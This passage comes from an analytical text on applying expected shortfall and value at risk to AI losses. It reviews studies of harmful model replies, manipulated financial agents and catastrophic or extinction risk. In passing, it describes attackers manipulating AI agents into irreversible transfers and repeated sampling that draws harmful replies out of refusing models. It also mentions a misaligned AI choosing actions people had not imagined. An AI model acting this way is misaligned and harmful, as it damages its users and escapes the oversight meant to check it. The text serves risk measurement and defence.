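A limit on ES would affect a developer's conduct only if the regulator applied it to the harm done to everyone rather than to the developer's own loss. In the example, a limit of $200bn on society's ES would require the developer to reduce either the probability of the event from 0.5% to 0.2% or the harm from $1tn to $400bn.

The penalty for exceeding the limit also has to come before the disaster, because a fine afterwards would come out of the same $50bn the victims are claiming. It could be a premium that rises when precautions are poor, or an order to stop the activity. If the disaster is expected only once in 200 years, a regulator has almost no chance of learning from losses whether its true annual probability is 0.5% or 0.2%, so either penalty requires someone with the right to inspect the firm. If inspectors can't tell either, the regulator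 can still limit the scale of the activity directly, as a bank can limit how much insurance a trader may sell regardless of the ES calculated by its model.

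## Tail measures for AI losses that recur

Nobody has a record of trillion-dollar AI disasters, but many AI failures are small and happen often enough to count. A developer can produce new observations by sending a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) the same prompt thousands of times, whereas a bank can't rerun last year's markets. Repeated sampling removes much of the sample-size problem that limits backtests, but the tail estimate still depends heavily on which prompts the developer sends and how it scores the replies.

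### Averaging the worst replies

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, sent 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects to 11 language models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Three language models acted as judges and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, with higher scores for worse replies. The paper combines the four scores, h₁ to h₄, into what it calls cumulative log-risk:

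$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln(1-h_i).$$

A reply that scores 0.5 on every count has a log-risk of 2.8, and one that scores 0.9 on every count has a log-risk of 9.2. The main result for each model is ES at 95%, called CVaR, which is the average log-risk for the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of the 901.

| Model | Mean log-risk | ES at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
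| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

In Abhishek and colleagues' results for 11 models, ES added little to the mean on the prompts they used. They argue that averages conceal tail risk, and they report more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar averages, but their own table doesn't support this. Whenever one model has at least twice the ES of another, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. Ranking the models by mean instead of ES changes the order of only one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

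Comparing models by ES also requires a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful. Suppose two models each have two replies in the tail, with scores of 5 and 5 for the first model and 1 and 8 for the second. The first model has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every score keeps the replies in the same order but gives the second model the higher average, 32.5 against 25. Squaring doesn't change which model has the higher VaR, because VaR depends only on the score at one rank. Losses in money have a natural scale, but Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful for ordering replies, not as calibrated probabilities of harm, so a difference in ES is hard to interpret.

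A single extreme score can also dominate the result. The paper's formula includes a constant of one in a million to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so a reply that scores 1 on any count has a log-risk of at least 13.8. With a constant of one in a billion, the minimum would be 20.7. Another weakness is that one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the model that came out best, although the judges didn't know which model had written each reply. A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer.

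### Keeping the tail below a limit

ES can also help decide which replies a model may give. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) generate several replies to each of a sample of prompts and ask people to rate every reply, for example for toxicity. A cheaper automatic scorer, whose scores may differ from people's ratings, rates the same replies. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, the researchers discard the replies above it and record each prompt's worst human rating among the rest. They then calculate ES across the prompts, add a margin for sampling error, and choose the highest cut-off that keeps the total within the limit.

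Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the limit on ES at 95% is 0.25. If a cut-off gives an estimated ES of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.02, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.233. This is below the limit, so the cut-off is acceptable. The model declines to answer a prompt if no reply passes the cut-off.

The paper proves that, with enough rated prompts, the true ES stays within the limit with about the chosen confidence, no matter how poorly the automatic scorer agrees with people. A poor scorer only makes the model refuse more often. The guarantee requires bounded ratings and future prompts from the same population as the rated ones. The bound keeps ES finite, but the top rating may then cover both a vile insult and instructions that could kill many people.

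### Estimating rare failures

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if the user asks again, because it chooses words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. An automatic judge scored the replies, and those scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

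Since 10,000 attempts are expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect replies from that version, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here p and q are the probabilities of reply xᵢ under the original and the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated chance of writing a harmful reply is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies sampled directly from the original would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched direct sampling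 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The result is the probability of a harmful reply and does not measure how harmful the reply is, so it is closer to the exceedance rate behind VaR than to ES. It also applies only to one exact wording of a request, and innocuous rewording changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory to extend their estimates to new requests, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm.

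*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. The method randomly draws 40 tokens (words or parts of words) with the help of a small second model, and the model under test answers the resulting text. Each answer is scored by its length or repetitiveness. The method then keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, searches among similar prompts for even worse answers, and repeats.

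For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the prompts produced answers longer than 878 tokens. A tenth of those answers exceeded 1,719 tokens, a tenth of those exceeded 8,118, and about a third of those reached 20,000. The probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would have produced only about one such answer.

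The first three thresholds are also estimates of VaR at 90%, 99% and 99.9%. VaR roughly doubles from 90% to 99%, but grows by a factor of 4.7 from 99% to 99.9%. An analyst with data only up to the 99% level who assumed another doubling would have predicted about 3,400 tokens, less than half of the 99.9% estimate. Underestimates like this can cost money directly, because longer answers use more computing power.

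The probability of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models given prompts from the same source. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, it was 54.5% with one source of random prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates in deployment.

### Prompts that users choose

A model's ES depends on which prompts the tester includes. Suppose 45 of 900 prompts score 8 and the rest score 1, so ES at 95% is 8. If the tester adds 900 harmless prompts that score 0, the worst 5% is now 90 prompts, half of which score only 1, and ES falls to 4.5. Testing on a representative sample of real requests avoids this problem for accidents in ordinary use.

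Expected shortfall (ES) over ordinary requests can understate the risk of deliberate misuse. ES at 95% is the highest average loss that can result from reweighting outcomes so that none becomes more than 20 times as likely, but a malicious user can send only a prompt that makes up one in a billion ordinary requests. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. A developer worried about misuse therefore learns more from searching for the worst prompt that people are likely to find than from averaging over typical ones.

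A harmful reply is also not yet a loss in money or lives. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, divides the expected loss from failures into three factors:

$$E[\text{loss}] = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm}].$$

Tests of a model's replies mostly inform the first factor. The second depends on safeguards such as spending limits and human approval, and the third on what the system can affect. Nobody has yet tested R-BED in practice, but the formula shows how much more than a toxicity score is needed to estimate a financial loss.

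### AI value at risk

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, estimates a firm's annual loss in dollars. In his example, criminals tamper with the data behind a decision system so that it favours men over women. The firm loses productivity and may have to pay fines or damages. Enríquez assumes a range for each input:

| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
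| Attempted attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Lost productivity per successful attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of fines or damages | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines or damages | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Two more ranges, for the attackers' ability and the firm's defences, determine how many attacks succeed. In 1,000 simulations, the mean annual loss is $55,884, the 10th percentile is $30,743 and the 90th percentile is $87,879. Enríquez considers the results unstable at both ends, so he keeps only those between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The 95% VaR of the remaining results is $81,589.

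The figure of $81,589 is below the 90th percentile of the full results, so it can't be VaR at 95% in the usual sense. It is the 95th percentile of only the middle 80% of results, which is the 86th percentile of the full set (10 + 0.95 × 80). Losses exceed it in about one simulated year in seven, though a reader would expect one in 20. The 100 worst results have no effect on it. If each of them were $100m, the figure would still be $81,589, while ES at 90% would be $100m.

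Instability is a weak reason to discard the tail of a simulation, because a computer can easily run 100,000 simulations instead of 1,000, which would make the tail estimates steadier. But more simulations wouldn't make the tail realistic. The simulation assumes at most ten attacks a year and at most $22,000 lost in each, so the annual loss can't exceed $220,000. Because these assumptions rule out a very large loss, ES would add little to the mean and VaR here.

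### AI agents in finance

The choice of measure matters much more in the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). Both researchers work in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but the August 2026 paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They simulate 500,000 customer sessions in which an AI agent, a system that acts as well as producing text, takes up to 12 consequential actions, such as moving money. In 3% of sessions, an attacker manipulates the agent. An attack simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, extends their reach and makes losses harder to recover. Some harmful actions are irreversible transfers, with a median loss of $80,000.

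Before any controls, the mean loss per session is $1,775. At the 99% level, VaR is about $17,000 and ES is about $166,000. The worst 1% of sessions therefore account for about 94% of the mean loss, and nearly all of them involve an attack. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of a harmful action, as if they were independent, would give a mean loss of only $838.

Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 and add two controls in equal amounts. One is human review, which blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. The other makes losses easier to reverse and reduces how far they spread. VaR soon falls below the limit, but ES levels off above it.

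The irreversible transfers explain the difference. Even with heavy review, one gets through in about 0.066% of sessions. VaR at 99% doesn't depend on the size of such a rare loss, so it falls as the controls reduce more common losses. In the calculation of ES, these transfers fill 6.6% of the worst 1% of sessions. At $80,000 each, they contribute

$$\frac{0.00066}{0.01} \times \$80{,}000 \approx \$5{,}300,$$

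which is already twice the limit. With a million sessions a year, the firm would suffer about 660 irreversible transfers while its VaR stayed within the limit. In the cheapest solution that Nagaraj and Lee find, the firm makes about 99% of these transfers impossible, for instance by denying the agent permission to make them.

They also prove that no amount of review or reversibility can satisfy the ES limit, but the proof assumes that review never stops an irreversible transfer. They acknowledge that the result weakens if review stops some. In the worst scenario they allow, these transfers alone give an ES of about $148,000. Because the transfers occur in fewer than 1% of sessions, ES falls in proportion to the share of them that review stops. Review would have to stop more than 98% of them to bring ES down to $2,500. A firm might manage that by requiring manual approval of every large payment.

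All the inputs are assumptions, including the attack rate, the chance of a harmful action, the share of losses the firm recovers, the $80,000 median and the limit. Nagaraj and Lee call them illustrative and don't offer the results as forecasts. A mean loss of $1,775 per session would add up to about $1.8bn over a million sessions, so no sensible firm would run this agent without controls. The gap between $17,000 and $166,000 is therefore not evidence about real agents.

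ES adds information when a firm knows of a specific large loss, has some basis for estimating its probability, and would otherwise see only a VaR that leaves out the loss's size. The ES estimate is then only as good as the estimated probability.

### Failures that many deployments share

A firm usually cares more about its total annual loss than about the loss in one session, and that total depends on whether failures are independent. Srivastava recommends keeping expected, stressed and tail loss separate and disclosing failures that share a cause. A stressed loss is the loss in a specified bad scenario, whatever its probability.

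Suppose an AI agent handles a million refund requests a year. It makes a mistake in 1% of cases, safeguards catch 90% of the mistakes, and each mistake they miss costs $50. Each year there is also a 0.5% chance that a faulty update lets another 5,000 wrong refunds past the safeguards before anyone notices.

| Annual loss | Independent mistakes only | With possible faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $51,250 |
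| Stressed loss (the update is faulty) | – | $300,000 |
| VaR at 99% | $53,700 | $54,100 |
| ES at 99% | $54,200 | $177,000 |

When mistakes are independent, the firm needs to know little more than the expected loss. The faulty update hardly changes the expected loss or VaR, but it more than triples ES. If the firm can't estimate the probability of a faulty update, it can't calculate this ES, but it can still report the stressed loss of $300,000.

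A model used by many firms can create the same problem on a larger scale. Nagaraj and Lee simulate the amount needed at the 99% level to cover recoverable losses. It is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if all 256 share one underlying model. The shared fleet still needs 65% less per agent than a single agent does, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they say it gets essentially no benefit from diversification. But they also prove that a fleet exposed to a common shock has a minimum ES per agent that doesn't shrink as the fleet grows, because one bad update or successful attack can affect every agent at once.

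Using different models helps, but Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with different models can still fail together if they follow each other's behaviour more closely under stress. An attack can also spread from agent to agent. If each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, an attack that starts with one agent compromises about two in total. With an average of 0.9, the total is about ten, and above 1 the attack can spread through much of the fleet. Firms can reduce this risk by limiting which agents can reach each other.

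ES is subadditive, so a supervisor can add up different firms' ES figures to get an upper bound on their combined ES, even without knowing how closely the firms' failures depend on each other. The bound may be much too high if failures are nearly independent, and it holds only if each firm's estimate includes the failures it shares with other firms.

Records of everyday use are a poor guide to the probability of a shared failure. A million sessions with one version of a model provide a million observations of everyday mistakes, but only one of whether that version has a flaw that affects everyone. If a developer releases ten versions a year and one in 200 has such a flaw, there is a 78% chance that a five-year record will include no flawed version.

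## Tail measures for AI catastrophes without precedent

For the worst AI catastrophes, an analyst has no loss record, no complete list of possible events, and no agreed upper bound or unit of loss. A firm worried about a faulty update, by contrast, knows which event it fears and roughly what a wrong refund costs.

The most familiar of these problems is the lack of a historical record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews risk management for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It notes that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Analysts can partly make up for missing data by breaking a scenario into steps. In one method the paper describes, they estimate how an attack would go without AI, then use AI test results to judge how much AI would help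 at each step. Researchers have used this method to build nine models of cyber risk.

It is hard to list every possible AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst can't assign a probability to an event that isn't on the list. Suppose the analyst lists five disasters, of which at most one can happen in a year, each with an annual probability of 0.1% and a loss of $1tn. At the 99% level, VaR is zero and ES is $500bn. If the analyst has overlooked six more disasters of the same kind, the true VaR and ES are both $1tn.

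Expected shortfall (ES) is an average, so it requires losses to be measured on a common scale. AI could cause economic damage, deaths, a loss of public trust, or violations of people's rights, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these harms may not share one. More data or a complete list of possible catastrophes would not settle which harms to count or how to compare them, because that depends on what people value.

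### Are AI losses fat-tailed?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that they could be. Its model has a single control parameter, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system. Below a threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a new state, with a loss that depends on the size of the jump. The parameter varies at random, so it sometimes crosses the threshold.

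In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of z, the distance by which the parameter passes the threshold. If the loss L equals the jump, then

$$P(L > x) = P(z > x^2).$$

The tail of the loss therefore depends on the distribution of z. If z is exponential with a mean of 1, the chance of a loss above 10 is about 1 in 10⁴³. If z is Pareto with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1, the chance is 1 in 100. In the Pareto case the loss has a tail index of 2, so its tail is still thinner than that of z. The threshold explains why losses can appear suddenly, but in this version any fat tail comes from the assumption about z. Perrier accepts that different assumptions give different tails.

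The main theorem is also inconsistent with its proof. In the theorem, the probability of a very large loss is close to the probability of crossing the threshold, which would require the extra distance z needed for such a loss to shrink towards zero. But the distance derived in the proof grows with the loss, as x² does here.

Perrier also mentions jumps that are largest just past the threshold. If the loss is 1 divided by the square root of z, almost any distribution of the parameter gives a power law with a tail index of 2. This would be a real mechanism for fat tails, but it implies that a system slightly past the threshold does more damage than one far past it, which seems odd for an AI catastrophe. The paper has no data for choosing between the two versions.

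In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) use actual incidents to argue that a single AI failure can do increasing harm, which they see as "signs of thickening tails". In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements by its AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions. Trout and colleagues also cite studies that find AI systems gaining capabilities faster than reliability.

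These examples show that AI can now cause larger losses than it did in 2022, but they are weak evidence about the shape of the tail. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so it about quadrupled over the period. With four times as many losses from the same Pareto distribution, the typical largest loss would be four times as high if α is 1 and twice as high if α is 2. The record loss can therefore rise even if the tail hasn't changed. The examples are also a selection of notable cases, and some are still only claims in court.

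The same paper estimates that AI usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even a clear fall in the incident rate wouldn't rule out a fat tail, because the rate doesn't measure the size of the losses.

Trout and colleagues have a better argument based on market concentration. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms at once. But losses from shared failures don't have to follow a power law. If a defect costs each of 10,000 firms $1m, the total is $10bn and can't go higher unless the defect spreads or the losses cause further losses. Trout and colleagues say only that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control them.

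Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several more work for insurers or brokers, including QBE, Generali, Aon and Tysers. These firms benefit if businesses see AI risk as serious but insurable. The other authors include academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Not every author endorses every claim.

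The nearest loss data come from cyber incidents, for which published estimates of α range from 0.6 to 0.7. AI failures may have similar tails, since many would spread through the same networks, but this is only an analogy. An analyst can't justify assuming a thin tail either. It makes sense to calculate the measures for several values of α, which requires a loss cap for the lower ones.

### How the cap determines ES

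Suppose that a year's AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1m, and count every loss above a cap H as equal to H. Measure losses in millions of dollars, and let s be the probability of a larger loss. The uncapped loss at that point in the tail is s^(−1/α), so

$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = \frac{1}{0.01}\int_0^{0.01} \min\left(s^{-1/\alpha},\,H\right)ds.$$

The cap applies where s is below H^(−α). Splitting the integral at that point gives, for α equal to 1,

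$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = 100\left[\int_{1/H}^{0.01}\frac{ds}{s} + H\cdot\frac{1}{H}\right] = 100\left[\ln\frac{H}{100} + 1\right],$$

and for α equal to 1/2,

$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = 100\left[\int_{1/\sqrt{H}}^{0.01}\frac{ds}{s^2} + H\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\right] = 100\left[2\sqrt{H} - 100\right].$$

A cap of $1tn means that H is one million, and a cap of $100tn means that H is 100 million.

| Tail index α | VaR at 99% | ES at 99%, cap $1tn | ES at 99%, cap $100tn |
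|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $21.5m | $64.4m | $64.6m |
| 1.1 | $65.8m | $473m | $565m |
| 1 | $100m | $1.02bn | $1.48bn |
| 1/2 | $10bn | $190bn | $1.99tn |

When α is 1.5, the choice of cap has almost no effect on ES, provided the cap is high. When α is 1, raising the cap a hundredfold increases ES by 45%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. When α is 1/2, the same change multiplies ES by more than ten. About half of ES then comes from losses that reach the cap, which have an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 with the lower cap and 1 in 10,000 with the higher one. Raising the cap doesn't change VaR in any row.

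The choice between these two caps is a realistic one. Trout and colleagues put the US losses from the September 2001 attacks at roughly $150bn and those from the COVID-19 pandemic at roughly $20tn. A cap of $1tn would therefore exclude a disaster on the scale of one that has already happened, while $100tn is close to a year's output for the whole world. (The smoother method of Taleb and Cirillo also needs an upper bound, so it wouldn't settle the matter.)

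An insurer or a shareholder can set the cap on losses at the most they would have to pay, but a government concerned with total harm has no such limit.

### Putting a price on extinction

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction in a given year. Extinction would then make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the 99% VaR would still equal a less extreme loss.

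ES needs a value for the loss. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10m, extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion, and it alone adds

$$\frac{0.001}{0.01} \times \$80\text{ quadrillion} = \$8\text{ quadrillion}$$

to ES at 99%. This is around 70 times the world's annual output. No firm or government could hold that much capital.

The $10m figure also wasn't designed for catastrophes. Governments in rich countries use values of this size for small risks to a few people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10m to prevent one expected death. Applied to a 0.1% risk for everyone, the same value implies that each person alive would pay $10,000 a year to remove the risk. The total would be $80tn, or roughly two-thirds of world output, and most people couldn't afford their share. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would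 otherwise have been born, and philosophers disagree about whether to count them.

An analyst can avoid putting a price on extinction by measuring the loss in lives. Extinction then adds 800 million deaths to expected shortfall. But economic damage needs a separate figure, and somebody still has to compare the two.

The dollar figure can still help to rank options. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. The first would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. The second would halve the probability of a $1tn disaster, from 0.5% to 0.25%. If lives are valued at $10m each and nothing else can go wrong, the first programme lowers ES by $800tn and the second by $250bn. The first ranks higher unless extinction counts as a loss of less than $25tn, or about $3,000 a life. At $10m a life, it also ranks higher for any original probability of extinction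 above about 1 in 3 million, as long as the programme still cuts that probability by a tenth.

ES adds nothing to this ranking. When all the possible disasters together have a probability below 1%, and ordinary losses are left out, ES at 99% is exactly 100 times the expected loss. The government would reach the same decision using expected losses, without having to choose a confidence level. That choice greatly affects the size of ES. The same extinction risk adds $1.6 quadrillion to ES at 95% and $80 quadrillion at 99.9%.

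### The dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument about catastrophes that dominate an average. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much society should give up now to protect itself against a small chance of ruin.

In the version of his model that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* presents, C is future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set to 1. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people become poorer, in proportion to C^(−η), where η measures their aversion to risk. The amount of present consumption that people would exchange for one sure extra unit in the future is

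$$E[M] = \beta\,E\left[C^{-\eta}\right],$$

where β discounts the future. Weitzman adds a minimum D, below which consumption cannot fall, and links it to the value people place on a statistical life. The dismal theorem states that E[M] grows without limit as D approaches zero, if the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail on the side of ruin.

Such a tail can arise from ignorance alone. Suppose the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed with an unknown spread. An analyst who estimates the spread from a limited number of observations has to allow for it being much larger than the estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into one with power-law tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but C^(−η) grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, and exponential growth eventually outweighs any power-law decline.

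For example, suppose that η is 2, there is no discounting, and consumption falls below e^(−x) times today's level with probability x^(−3) for x above 1. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, the chance of reaching it is about 1%, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times as much as one today, so the floor adds about 100 to E[M]. If the floor is 0.01% of today's consumption, the chance of reaching it is about one-eighth as large, but an extra unit is worth 100 million times as much as one today, so the floor adds about 128,000. If log consumption relative to today instead followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, E[M] would be only about 7.4, even with no floor.

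Weitzman's floor has the same role as the loss cap in calculating ES. He argued that existing knowledge can't bound the damage from climate change narrowly enough, and that this uncertainty can matter more than the discount rate, which had been the usual subject of dispute.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. It requires a sufficiently fat tail and unlimited harm from falling consumption. If people assign a finite value to the worst outcome, the expected loss is finite, and economists can compare costs and benefits in the usual way.

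Nordhaus is right that nobody has to accept an infinite answer, but a finite answer is useful only if people can roughly agree on the floor. In the example, two finite floors give answers that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in 2009 and later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). Nordhaus's objection does not refute the basic idea that, when the tail is fat, an assumption about the worst case can determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

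The choice of utility function has a similar effect in economic models of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who can build transformative AI, which would greatly speed up economic growth but might cause extinction. Extinction counts as zero welfare, so the loss is finite and the planner may accept some risk. If q is the probability of extinction, the planner builds the system as long as

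$$(1-q)\,W_{\text{AI}} \ge W_0,$$

where W_AI is lifetime welfare with successful AI and W₀ is welfare without it. In one case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the measure of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of no more than about 0.0028%, or 1 in 36,000.

The limit is so low because utility in this case has a ceiling. People soon become so rich that further growth adds almost nothing to their welfare, so they have little to gain from the gamble. With risk aversion of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the planner accepts much more risk. In the paper's model, more patient people would also tolerate a higher immediate risk, because they care more about future growth. A government using this model would therefore have to determine how much the very rich gain from becoming richer, which AI safety research can't help answer.

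### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to lengthen the list of possible catastrophes and attach numbers to it. Their model is an exercise in American terrorism insurance. A 2024 request for data asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. For AI, the process would have six steps:

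1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organization or a government body, writes a detailed account of one imaginary AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters meanwhile watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for real and imagined events.
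5. It publishes the account and the new estimates.
6. It writes another account, and the process starts again.

One example is a terrorist who uses AI to help make a nerve agent and then releases it on the New York subway.

The result of step 4 is an expected loss from catastrophes,

$$\lambda_O\,\xi_O + \lambda_I\,\xi_I,$$

where λ is the yearly frequency and ξ the average loss, for observed (O) and imagined (I) events. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't use the process and notices only a fraction of the imagined risk. If the imagined events have a frequency of 0.1% a year and an average loss of $500bn, they add $500m to the expected annual loss. An analyst who notices a fifth of this would be $400m too low.

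That comparison assumes the underwriters' estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but these cancel out over many scenarios. In practice, underwriters who read the same research and share the same assumptions may all be wrong in the same direction, and without real catastrophes nobody would find out.

The process doesn't calculate VaR or ES, but its estimates could serve as inputs for both. Suppose the underwriters estimate a 2% annual chance of an AI outage that costs $20bn and a 0.4% annual chance of an infrastructure failure that costs $200bn, but can't agree on the chance of an engineered pandemic that would cost $10tn. Also suppose that at most one of the three happens in a year.

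| Probability of the pandemic | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20bn | $192bn |
| 0.1% | $20bn | $1.09tn |
| 1% | $200bn | $10tn |

ES varies by a factor of about 50, almost entirely because of a probability that no one can confirm from past records. The terrorism exercise is of limited help here because insurers mainly use it to estimate the size of the loss. Engineers and insurers can estimate what a given bomb would do to a given street. The probability of that exact bomb at that exact corner is close to zero, but an insurer needs the probability of the whole class of similar attacks.

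Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers separate from the underwriters so that a frightening story doesn't automatically receive a high probability. This is sensible, but their proof that it helps assumes that underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets larger. They seem at least as likely to become less accurate, because larger disasters are less like anything they have priced.

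The method also requires the average loss per catastrophe to be finite, and its formulas for uncertainty require a finite variance. Pareto losses with α of 2 or less don't have a finite variance unless the analyst caps them. The method can therefore add events to the list, but it doesn't determine how bad the worst of them could be.

Carpenter and colleagues discuss other limitations. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. Scenario writers may prefer dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. A misaligned AI system might choose an action because people hadn't imagined it, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret. They also warn against banning a technology merely because someone can describe it ending the world. If an analyst assigns an infinite loss to a single imaginable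 event, that event outweighs every possible benefit, however unlikely it is.

The accounts may be more useful than the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues want each account to include a turning point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, a security agency that learned of the suspicious request to the AI system could check laboratories for missing materials. A government can act on such a turning point without knowing whether the annual probability is 0.01% or 0.1%.

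### Whether to report ES for frontier AI

Ziosi and colleagues mention VaR and CVaR (ES) as examples of measures that an analyst can derive from a probability distribution of consequences. They are describing general risk-management practice and don't recommend either measure for frontier AI. They found little research on how to express frontier AI risk in numbers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates in any format, from a label such as "moderate" to a probability range paired with a range of damage in euros.

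They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. A single figure may be particularly unsuitable for loss of control, because the term covers many scenarios that can affect each other.

The best argument for using ES is that nobody can calculate it without stating how bad the worst outcomes are. A developer can report an accurate 99% VaR of $20bn without saying whether the remaining 1% of cases includes a $200bn failure or the end of humanity. To report ES, it has to give a probability for each severe outcome, a value for the loss, and a cap if the tail requires one. An outsider who disagrees can change one of these inputs and see how much the ES changes, which isn't possible with a rating such as "moderate".

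This argument is a better reason to publish the inputs than to publish the final number. A table of scenarios with their probabilities and losses would show the same assumptions, and readers could check it more easily. The table could also include a severe scenario that nobody can credibly assign a probability to, as a bank's stress tests can.

The best argument against ES is that people will use the number without the assumptions behind it. If α is 1/2, a developer can cut its reported ES from $1.99tn to $190bn by lowering the cap from $100tn to $1tn, without making anything safer. It can also cut the figure by lowering a probability that nobody can test. Once a regulator limits the figure, the developer has a reason to make those changes. A bank can also adjust its model, but its supervisor can at least compare the forecasts for ordinary trading days with what happened.

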